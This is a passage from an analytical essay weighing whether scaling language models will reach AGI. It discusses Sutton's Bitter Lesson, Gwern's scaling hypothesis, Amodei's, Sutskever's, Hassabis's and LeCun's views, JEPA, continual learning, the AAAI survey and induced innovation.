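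"Generality debt" is perhaps their most practical point. An engineer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to tell whether it works. The engineer must still make those decisions later, when the system is in use and harder to change. The remaining trap is exclusion. If the aim is a single universal intelligence, experts from other disciplines and the communities that will live with the results have little part in setting it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several more specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them.

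Some in industry reach a similar conclusion for commercial reasons. Ruchir Puri, IBM's chief scientist, argues in Rubio-Licht's *AGI might have an efficiency problem* that AGI would be overkill for many tasks and that companies may do better with focused models. IBM sells AI services to companies, so this is also a sales argument, but the cost of running a very large model on a simple job is real.

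Defenders of the broad goal answer that it has worked. A laboratory that wanted only a better translator or chess program would have had little reason to train one network on most of the text on the internet and then see what it could do. Developers now use much the same methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning, for mathematics, programming, law and customer service, and specialised systems have lost ground in one field after another. On this view, the goal's vagueness was useful because it kept researchers from settling too early on one application, while a set of specific goals would have led to separate tools.

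History only partly supports this reply. OpenAI developed its GPT models with generality in mind, but the transformer, the network design used in nearly all LLMs, came from a Google team working on machine translation in 2017. The earlier surge of interest in deep learning owed much to a contest in labelling photographs. In both cases, work on narrow goals with clear measurements produced general methods, and laboratories with broad goals then explored how far those methods could go.

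The reply also does not address the illusion of consensus, because a goal that inspires good work can still leave people confused about whether anyone has reached it. Chollet's and Hendrycks's definitions partly solve this problem by keeping the goal broad while making it testable. Companies have been slow to adopt such definitions. Altman dismissed the term days before OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era, which suggests that companies still find a loose definition more convenient.

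## The case that more computing power is enough

Defenders of scaling believe, roughly, that a few simple methods already turn computation into ability, that models will gain the abilities they still lack as developers apply those methods on a larger scale, and that nobody has to work out how minds work first. Almost none of them thinks that a larger network and more text will produce AGI with nothing else changed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the most prominent defender of scaling, mostly uses the term to mean more compute across pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, with today's methods. The essayist Gwern came closer to meaning only larger networks and more text in 2020, when pretraining supplied most of the evidence. Forecasters who extend trend lines usually use the term most broadly, to include ordinary improvements in methods, because those improvements are part of their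 trends. Much of the argument draws on an essay that makes no claim about language models.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He argues that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but the available computing power looks roughly fixed over the length of a typical research project. Researchers who want better results before the project ends therefore build in what people know about the problem. This works until far more computation becomes available and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the handcrafted one.

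Many computer-chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. These researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game, but the programs that succeeded combined large-scale search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good each position is.

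In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a noisy signal. These statistical methods did much more computation, and they won. Early computer vision programs searched for edges and simple geometric shapes. Modern neural networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture, and certain kinds of invariance, and they perform much better.

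Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term but in the long run plateaus and even holds back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales computation through search and learning. He advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and to leave out their own ideas about space, objects or other agents.

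The vision example fits the lesson imperfectly, because convolution builds in human knowledge about images, namely that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The lesson therefore supports building in less knowledge as computation becomes cheaper, but not the claim that all built-in knowledge is harmful.

The lesson could hold without LLMs ever reaching AGI. Sutton favours whichever methods make good use of extra computation. Hidden Markov models beat handcrafted speech systems, as the lesson predicts, but deep learning, which uses more computation and even less human knowledge, later replaced them. Someone who cited the pattern in 1990 as proof that hidden Markov models would be enough would have been wrong. A new method could replace LLMs in the same way.

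It isn't clear that LLMs are the kind of method Sutton recommends. Developers do not program grammar or facts into them, which fits his advice. But the models learn from text that people wrote, and his essay ends by asking for agents that can discover as we do, rather than ones that contain what we have discovered. Sutton himself has criticised LLMs. Reinforcement learning brings them closer to his ideal. DeepSeek's model learned without examples that checking its work improved its answers, although it started from a network already trained on human text.

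The argument also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Sutton says that if the amount of available computation stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance.

### Why predicting text might produce general ability

Sutton explains why methods that exploit computation win, but not why predicting text should be one of them. Gwern (2020) made that argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

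He contrasted this with the view he attributed to DeepMind at the time. On that view, AGI requires a series of algorithms that together replicate a mammal's brain, and researchers have to invent these one by one before scaling them up. Both views hold that AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, but they differ on how many inventions are still missing.

Gwern's argument starts from prediction error, measured in bits per character. A program that guesses blindly among the 256 possible values of a byte needs 8 bits for each character. As the error falls, the model has to pick up different things:

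| Error (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Sentences that make sense, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for a human predictor |

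Most of the reduction in error comes early, from learning common surface patterns. Later gains are tiny and much harder to get. One of Gwern's examples is a sentence of about 70 characters in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit of error over the whole sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly changes the average. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds even less. The last small reductions in error therefore require the abilities we associate with thinking, such as tracking causes or other people's intentions. A model that predicted every text as well as a person does would need all of these abilities.

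However, the human level of prediction error is uncertain. Gwern puts the remaining gap at more than 0.4 bits per character, but he also quotes Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 for English. If the true figure is near 1.3, most or all of the gap disappears, even though the models of 2020 did not reason as well as people. Average error is too imprecise a measure to show when a model has reached human level.

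The essay also explains why scale should bring learning from context, which means picking up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. On this account, a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions, and the ones that memorise are the quickest to learn. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so it memorises when the dataset is small. Internet-scale text contains far too many sums to store, and the general procedure then takes less space than memorising them. The text also contains countless small tasks that differ slightly from one another. Eventually, learning to infer the task from the preceding text takes less space than learning every task separately. GPT-3 was far better at learning from context than GPT-2, which was less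 than a hundredth of its size.

Variety seems to matter as much as size. Gwern points to video games with computer-generated levels, where agents that practise on hundreds of levels learn only those, but with thousands they begin to manage levels they have never seen. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when it built the first GPT models, recalls something similar in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). GPT-1 did not generalise well after learning from a narrow collection of fiction. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the internet, and when researchers gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the list with a rough linear regression that no one had taught it.

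Gwern admits that the argument had long struck him as a magic trick. Perfect prediction may require intelligence, but a real model might need more text than exists, or might keep learning facts without ever acquiring the harder abilities. GPT-3 convinced him that this worry was wrong. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, objects that the enthusiasts' case then rests entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. It adds that a proof that enough scale would work in principle doesn't show when a model will get close enough. The objection was fair when the trend had only two points. It is weaker after several more generations of models, but those models also had better data and new forms of training, so it is unclear how much of their success came from size.

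Gwern's argument about text supports scaling in the narrow sense, but he already expected something broader. He imagined a model 100 times larger, trained on video and robotics data as well as text, at the core of a reinforcement-learning agent that practised thousands of tasks.

### When one kind of scaling slows down

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable. Predicting text is one such objective and reaching a goal that earns a reward is another, so the hypothesis also applies to reinforcement learning. He said that Anthropic sees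 log-linear gains on a wide variety of reinforcement-learning tasks, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points. He gave no figures, and on any one task such gains must level off eventually.

When larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains, developers can get more from reinforcement learning and from letting the trained model reason for longer before it answers. Each kind of scaling has diminishing returns, but overall progress need not slow down as long as one of them is still at an early stage.

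Defenders of this view also point out that many earlier objections failed. Amodei recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that critics first said models could learn syntax but not meaning, then that they could manage a sentence but not a paragraph, and later that the data would run out. Gwern quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who said the team behind the company's game-playing system kept waiting to hit a wall and never seemed to. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a reason to expect such progress, arguing that to predict the next token well, a model must understand the reality that produced it.

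The objection now is that models can't learn on the job. Amodei's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, compared them with his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He said a model does "a seven-out-of-ten job" on some text tasks, but he can't help it improve as he would an employee. Amodei replied that broad training may leave a model with much less to learn, and that it can pick up the rest from its context, which at a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for his version of AGI, "a country of geniuses in a data center", though he doesn't know for sure. Anthropic is also working on lasting learning. If AGI turned out to require that, and it needed a new method, more compute with today's methods would not have been enough.

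Patel also asked why companies build separate practice environments for spreadsheets and web browsers if their models can learn as people do. Amodei answered that developers want variety, as they did with GPT-2's training text, and do not expect to cover every skill. He accepts that people learn from far fewer words than models do. He explains the difference by placing pretraining somewhere between human learning and evolution, because a brain starts with inherited structure and a network starts with random numbers. This explanation makes the difference less surprising, but it doesn't show that more training can supply everything that evolution did.

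Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching the "country of geniuses" within ten years and about even odds of reaching it in one to three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he goes further and says that another year or two of the scaling laws would probably be enough. He says they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". This overstates the published laws, which predict only error, and with diminishing returns. He was more careful in 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works and that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact".

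Forecasters have quantified the same argument. In the years before 2025, the compute behind leading models grew about fourfold a year, and better methods made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains increased "effective compute" about twelvefold a year. Five years at that rate would bring an increase of about 250,000-fold, similar to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Other forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. On software tasks it rose from a few seconds in 2020 to almost an hour in 2024, and in early 2025 the trend pointed to several weeks by 2028. The trend has held so far, and by May 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Both calculations include better methods, so they support scaling in its broadest sense but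 provide little evidence about compute alone.

The same problem affects the argument from successive kinds of scaling. Developers have found a new use for compute each time they needed one, which is encouraging, but this success reflects invention as much as scaling. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a set of notes on his January 2026 essay, makes a related complaint. It compares his idea of scaling with Moore's law, the old rule about the growth of computer chips, which people kept reinterpreting so that it would still hold.

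A list of overcome barriers is also selective, because people forget the ones that remain. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) provides a better check, because he made predictions for the next two years and later graded them. He expected the largest vision models to become robust against images designed to fool them, and continual learning to come naturally once models trained on a live stream of data. By 2025 he rated robustness "not yet proven". He thought continual learning had strong support from research on scaling but that nobody was using it in practice. He judged his prediction that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data to be largely right. This record is respectable, but it doesn't show that every missing ability will arrive when predicted.

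### What would count against it

Gwern calculated in 2020 that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's error and that up to a thousandfold more compute would cut it by almost another 30%. He said he didn't know what the larger model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did. Six years later, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had much the same uncertainty.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, turn this into a general objection. They separate a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. (Gwern used "weak" differently, for DeepMind's search for several algorithms.) The weak hypothesis is easy to test. In the studies they cite, a tenfold increase in compute cuts error by about 15% to 55%, and a curve that went flat would refute the hypothesis. The strong hypothesis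 matters more, because nobody would care about the curve if it had no connection with ability. They argue that the strong hypothesis is unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict exactly which abilities will emerge or when, so a defender can always explain a missing ability by saying that the model was too small.

They also doubt some of the evidence for sudden new abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had shown in 2023 that a sharp jump can come from how researchers score a model. Suppose a sum counts as correct only if the model gets all five digits right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of correct sums goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. This weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, but the model still ends up much better at addition.

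The objection about measurement is more fundamental. Human intelligence tests are informative partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, LLMs' results lack the expected correlations, so an IQ score for a model means very little. They do not conclude that models lack intelligence, but they want researchers to register in advance which abilities they expect, at what scale and by what measure.

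The best reply is that the strong hypothesis doesn't have to include surprise in its definition, because a claim can be vague about details and still make a testable prediction. Forecasters who extend the time horizon don't know which tasks a model will master, but they do predict how long those tasks will be and by what date. Amodei made a similar prediction in 2023, that within three years a model would be hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that this had come true. But Patel had also assumed that such a system would automate much of white-collar work, and it had not.

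The reply shows that at least one version of the strong hypothesis is falsifiable. It doesn't show this for the versions people usually defend in public, because they rarely specify an ability, an amount of compute and a set of methods.

Lasting learning would be a good test of the claim that today's methods need only more compute. Suppose developers increase training compute a hundredfold with the methods of 2026, and prediction error and scores on checkable tasks keep improving. They then give the model a job for six months, with regular feedback, and its work in the last month is no better than in the first. This would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for definitions of AGI that include learning from experience. If prediction error instead stopped falling as compute grew, the weak hypothesis would fail, but reinforcement learning might still produce the missing abilities.

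Another test is whether models can do work without checkable answers. Amodei has described a possible failure in which models master everything that a program can verify, and many of those skills carry over to writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, but never fully. He considers this unlikely because he already sees substantial transfer. He has also said that it would be "crazy" to deny that his country of geniuses will exist by 2035, though he allows for delays from events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. If compute grows for another nine years without such a disruption and the country of geniuses still does not exist, he will have been wrong.

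## The case that further ideas are needed

Many researchers accept that scaling has worked so far but expect it to fall short of AGI. Some would keep LLMs and add one or two major inventions, such as a way for a model to keep learning after training. Others think that a network trained to predict text is the wrong foundation and that a different kind of system will have to replace it. The first group agrees more with the defenders of scaling than with the second group, though people often treat all the doubters as one group in public debate.

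### Keeping language models and adding to them

Ilya Sutskever helped make the case for scaling, first with the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 and later as OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Companies loved pretraining as a low-risk investment, because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, whereas nobody can promise results from research. But the data is finite, and Sutskever doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

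Sutskever is puzzled that models do very well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one, then brings back the first when told about the second. He suspects that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks with the public tests in mind, so scores rise faster than general skill. He compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a better career from a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did very well.

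Some of the ideas Sutskever expects would only save compute. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and the training then applies that one score to every step. A value function estimates how well the model is doing along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says developers can do the same things without them, more slowly. In the terms used earlier, a value function is a compute-equivalent gain, so a defender of scaling can welcome it.

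Sutskever considers it a fundamental problem that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he does not think more of the same training will fix it. He believes some principle of machine learning would, and he takes the existence of people as proof that better generalisation is possible. He has opinions on what the principle is but says circumstances prevent him from discussing them, so outsiders have little to assess. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and little else is known about it.

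Sutskever's plan also assumes that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a good idea works. He points out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has gradually moved in the same direction. In July 2025 he said it was "kind of 50/50" whether existing methods would be enough, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, and that about half of DeepMind's resources went to new ideas. By January 2026 he leaned towards needing one or two more big breakthroughs, and he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning as candidates (Kantrowitz,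 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). In a later interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he said the returns to scaling were still very substantial but a bit lower than at the start, and that he expected laboratories that can invent new algorithms to gain a bigger advantage.

Hassabis has a stake in this conclusion. He credits Google and DeepMind with most of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, so competing on new ideas would suit him better than competing on spending. He also sets an unusually high standard for AGI, requiring every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as physical skill. He could agree with Amodei about everything the next models will do and still not consider them AGI. He is sure that large foundation models, the class of broadly trained networks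 that includes LLMs, will be a key component of the final system, and questions only whether they will be enough on their own.

Sam Altman's position is less clear. In March 2026, Marcus publicised a remark by Altman in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman had bet that there was "another new architecture to find" that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM, the network language researchers mostly used before it. Marcus took this as an admission that scaling will not reach AGI.

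Altman predicted a large gain and advised people to look for it, but he did not say that AGI depends on it. He probably made the remark at TreeHacks, a Stanford student event, on 14 February. He told the audience there that second-year students, who are due to finish in 2028, would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). In a later Stanford talk, reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided", but conceded that LLMs seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring good judgment.

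It is hard to separate this camp from the defenders of scaling. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, reports that around the release of GPT-4 some researchers already felt that something more was needed. Reasoning models and tool use came later. Hassabis himself says that scaling up involves innovation. If continual learning arrives as a modest change to how companies train LLMs, both sides will probably say they expected it.

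### LeCun's case against predicting words

Yann LeCun expects LLMs to remain useful but thinks that human-level intelligence needs a different design. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

One of his arguments, which he has used in lectures since 2023, concerns errors that build up. Each token that an LLM produces becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere from which it cannot recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

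(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and errors are permanent, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never does. But the assumption that errors are permanent is weak. DeepSeek's model, for example, learned to check its work and try again.

LeCun's other main argument is that text carries too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is comparable to all the text used to train a large model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the raw count overstates how much information the child receives. LeCun replies that repetition makes the world predictable, which allows a system to learn from it. A better objection is that children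 born blind grow up with ordinary intelligence and a good understanding of objects and space. However, they still have touch, hearing and the results of their own movements, none of which an LLM gets from text.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Many video generators predict pixels, which are a poor target if the aim is to understand a scene. When wind blows through a tree, nobody can predict where each leaf will be a second later, and a network trained to do so will use most of its capacity on leaves. JEPA instead predicts a summary of the missing part of the input, and that summary can omit such details.

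V-JEPA 2, the version for video that Meta released in June 2025, learns in the following way. The training program hides large blocks of a video clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, known as representations or embeddings. A second network, the predictor, receives these along with the positions of the hidden blocks and predicts the representations of what is missing. To get the correct answer, a copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. The training then reduces

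the distance between P(E(x), z) and E′(y)

where x is the visible part, y the hidden part, z the position information, E the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the copy.

If the encoder turned every clip into the same list of numbers, the predictor would meet this objective perfectly without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse. LLMs avoid it because their targets are actual words, which training cannot change. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by never adjusting E′ to make the prediction easier. Instead, it sets the parameters of E′ to a running average of the encoder's recent parameters, so the target changes only slowly. Other versions of JEPA penalize the model when its representations stop differing between inputs.

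To make the system useful for acting as well as watching, Meta's researchers trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It takes the current representation and a proposed arm movement, and predicts the representation that will follow. The researchers give the robot a picture of the goal. To plan a movement, the program tries hundreds of possible movements in the predictor, measures how close each predicted result is to the representation of the goal, and searches again near the best movements. The arm carries out the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

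Meta tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training recordings. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Meta's system took 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated video of each possible outcome. These results support LeCun's claim that predicting summaries takes less computation than predicting pixels, and that the summaries keep what matters for the task.

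However, the tasks were short, and each laboratory made only about ten attempts at each one. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final one, so people had already broken the task into stages. The results also depended on the camera's position. The experiment does not show that the same method could plan a business trip, let alone a research programme.

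According to Transformer, LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, is aiming for world models that predict the effects of actions in general, including abstract ones. A manager who wants to enter a new market could then use such a system to break the goal into steps and simulate each of them. For now, according to Transformer, systems can simulate actions before taking them only in fairly short and specific tasks. The published robot results come from Meta, so they are evidence for the architecture rather than for anything AMI Labs has built. A robot can compare its predicted view with a photograph of a cup on a plate, but it is unclear what would replace the photograph when the goal is a successful product launch.

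### Imitation and generalisation

Richard Sutton objects to the source of LLMs' training signal. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a favourite of people who build LLMs, but he told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs largely mimic people. In pretraining, the right answer is whatever someone wrote, so the model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. An agent that learns from experience does something, sees the result and corrects its expectations. It needs a goal, because without one no result is better than another.

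Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto described a method for such learning in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After moving from situation s to s′ and receiving reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. If the agent rated its position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.8, with no reward yet, no discounting and α = 0.1, the first estimate rises to 0.53. The agent learns from each step without waiting for the final outcome. This is one way to train the value function that Sutskever wants, and Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system seems to use the same algorithm.

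Developers can answer that Sutton's description fits pretraining better than it fits current models. When a model writes a program that fails its tests, it encounters a consequence of its own action. On this view, imitation only supplies a starting point. When Patel put this to Sutton, Sutton doubted that imitation gives a model real knowledge to start from, because it gives the model no feedback on whether it was right.

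I think the reply succeeds for mathematics and code, where programs supply the consequences. It does less well elsewhere.

A salesperson learns from losing a customer, and a manager learns from a hire who leaves after a year. An LLM in use encounters similar situations all day, but its parameters don't change unless the developer later trains it on records of them.

Since the late 1990s, before LLMs existed, Marcus has argued that neural networks generalise well among examples like those they trained on and poorly outside that range. In one of his demonstrations, a network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in training is even and so ends in 0. Given 1111, a person who has seen a few examples copies it correctly, but the network outputs 1110 because its training never required a 1 in the last place. The network has learned to handle each position separately instead of learning,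 as the person did, a rule that applies to any digit. Marcus therefore wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

A modern LLM would pass this test easily, since transformers share what they learn across positions and the training text contains odd numbers. That doesn't refute the argument, because if developers widen the training data to cover almost every task, the weakness will rarely show but will still be there. This might be good enough for many office jobs but not for scientific discovery, where the interesting cases are the ones nobody has written about.

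In mid-2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. If LLMs can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, they argued, more data will stop helping once the data includes every task it ever could. They also cautioned that a trend can end without warning. Processor clock speeds and the speed of passenger aircraft both rose for decades and then levelled off, largely because going faster no longer made commercial sense.

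They called the evidence on extrapolation incomplete and only leaned towards the sceptical view, partly because LLMs did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. That reason now looks weak, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. They also discussed scaling mainly as larger models and more data. They foresaw that self-play training might work for code, but expected such domains to be exceptions.

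### The abilities in dispute

Doubters most often cite the lack of continual learning. A larger training run produces a better model, but the model's parameters are still fixed once training ends. Developers could keep adjusting the parameters while the model is in use, but each parameter contributes to many skills. Training on something new can therefore cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at things it already did well.

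Hassabis doubts that Amodei's alternative, learning from context, is deep enough. He told Kantrowitz that ideally the experience would change the model itself, and that nobody had worked out how to do this. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs did learn continuously, but only in games. Context is also limited, so a model six months into a job would have to choose what to keep, and choosing well is a large part of learning. Better summaries and longer contexts may still be enough for most jobs.

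Sutskever thinks continual learning changes the goal. He told Patel that a human would not count as an AGI if the term meant already having every skill. He instead imagines something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at once and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

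A related complaint is that models need far too many examples. By the age of 13 a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 150,000 times as many tokens. Larger networks learn more from each token, and the Chinchilla formula shows roughly how much. According to the formula, an infinitely large network would need about 320 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's loss, instead of 1.4 trillion. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, it would need about 190 billion. These reductions, by factors of about four and seven, are tiny compared with the 150,000-fold difference between Llama 3 and a child. The comparison is loose, because no child could predict internet text as well as Chinchilla does, but it suggests that a larger network of the same kind won't learn from as few examples as a person does.

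Sutskever accepts Amodei's appeal to evolution for vision and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, which weakens LeCun's example of the teenage driver. But he thinks the appeal fails for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People learn them quickly anyway, so he concludes that people have a better learning method. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as reasoning about space. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

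World models are harder to argue about because the two sides use the term for different things. LeCun means a system that makes abstract predictions about the effects of actions. Hassabis also thinks world models are essential to AGI, especially for long-term planning, but he sees the beginnings of one in Veo, Google's video generator, which has learned how liquids and objects behave. He admits its physics is not fully accurate. More video and compute would probably improve it, and DeepMind plans to combine these abilities in one model. It is still unclear whether a system that produces a convincing video of a falling glass can also work out what would have happened if someone had caught it. Altman accepts that world models matter for robotics but doesn't take this as a reason to doubt LLMs.

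Reliable long plans may depend on the other three abilities. Hassabis gives the example of a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. Reinforcement learning struggles with such goals because the score arrives late. If a project takes three months to succeed or fail, a laboratory can run only four rounds a year, however many chips it owns. The laboratory can run many copies of the project at once, but if the outcome depends on customers or patients, each copy needs its own customers or patients.

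However, models may only need to make fewer mistakes to complete longer plans. By LeCun's formula, a model that fails at each step with probability e has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A steady fall in errors would therefore produce rapidly growing time horizons without any new idea about planning, and a model that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better still. But this assumes that the plan is good. A model can carry out every step of a bad plan correctly, and Altman's concession was about judgment.

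### The AAAI survey

The best-known measure of expert doubt is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to Landymore, in *Tip the Scales*. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students, 67% worked or studied mainly in academia, and 19% were mainly in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). It was conducted among AAAI's members and the wider community by a panel of 24 researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel named long-term planning, continual learning and human-like memory among the shortcomings of current approaches, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports.

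The report appeared in March 2025, so the answers predate nearly all the models discussed here, and some respondents may have had little experience of reasoning models. Most also worked outside the companies that train the largest systems, so they had less financial reason to believe in scaling but also knew less about unreleased results. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, since it could mean pretraining alone or the whole research programme. Hassabis could answer "unlikely" today while putting half of his laboratory's effort into scaling, and LeCun would give the same answer.

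## The case that hardware limits will bring new methods

Sutskever expects a return to research because he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would change enough. Others expect new methods because developers may be unable to get the hardware for such an increase. They think engineers who can't buy more compute will find ways to do more with what they have. Economists have argued about this idea, which they call induced innovation, since the 1930s.

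### Why scarcity might direct invention

In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) asked why most inventions save labour and so few save capital. He answered that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", because inventors look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. In Europe, capital had grown faster than the labour supply for centuries, so inventors tried to save labour. He called inventions that respond to prices "induced" and all others "autonomous".

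Applied to AI, the argument gives reason to expect methods that save compute, but no particular reason to expect continual learning or better long-term planning unless these also save compute. The better generalisation that Sutskever discusses probably would, since a model that learned from fewer examples would need less training.

Hicks also noticed that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices if anyone had known about them. He thought the second kind was "perhaps not very common", but he had little doubt that it occurred. Laboratories with plenty of chips would have no use for a method that is worthwhile only when chips are scarce, but every laboratory can gain if scarcity leads someone to a method that would have been profitable anyway.

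By the 1960s economists had found a serious problem with the argument. W. E. G. Salter pointed out in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and doesn't care which of them it cuts. Even if chips double in price, a laboratory will be as pleased to save $30 million in salaries as to find a method that saves $30 million of compute.

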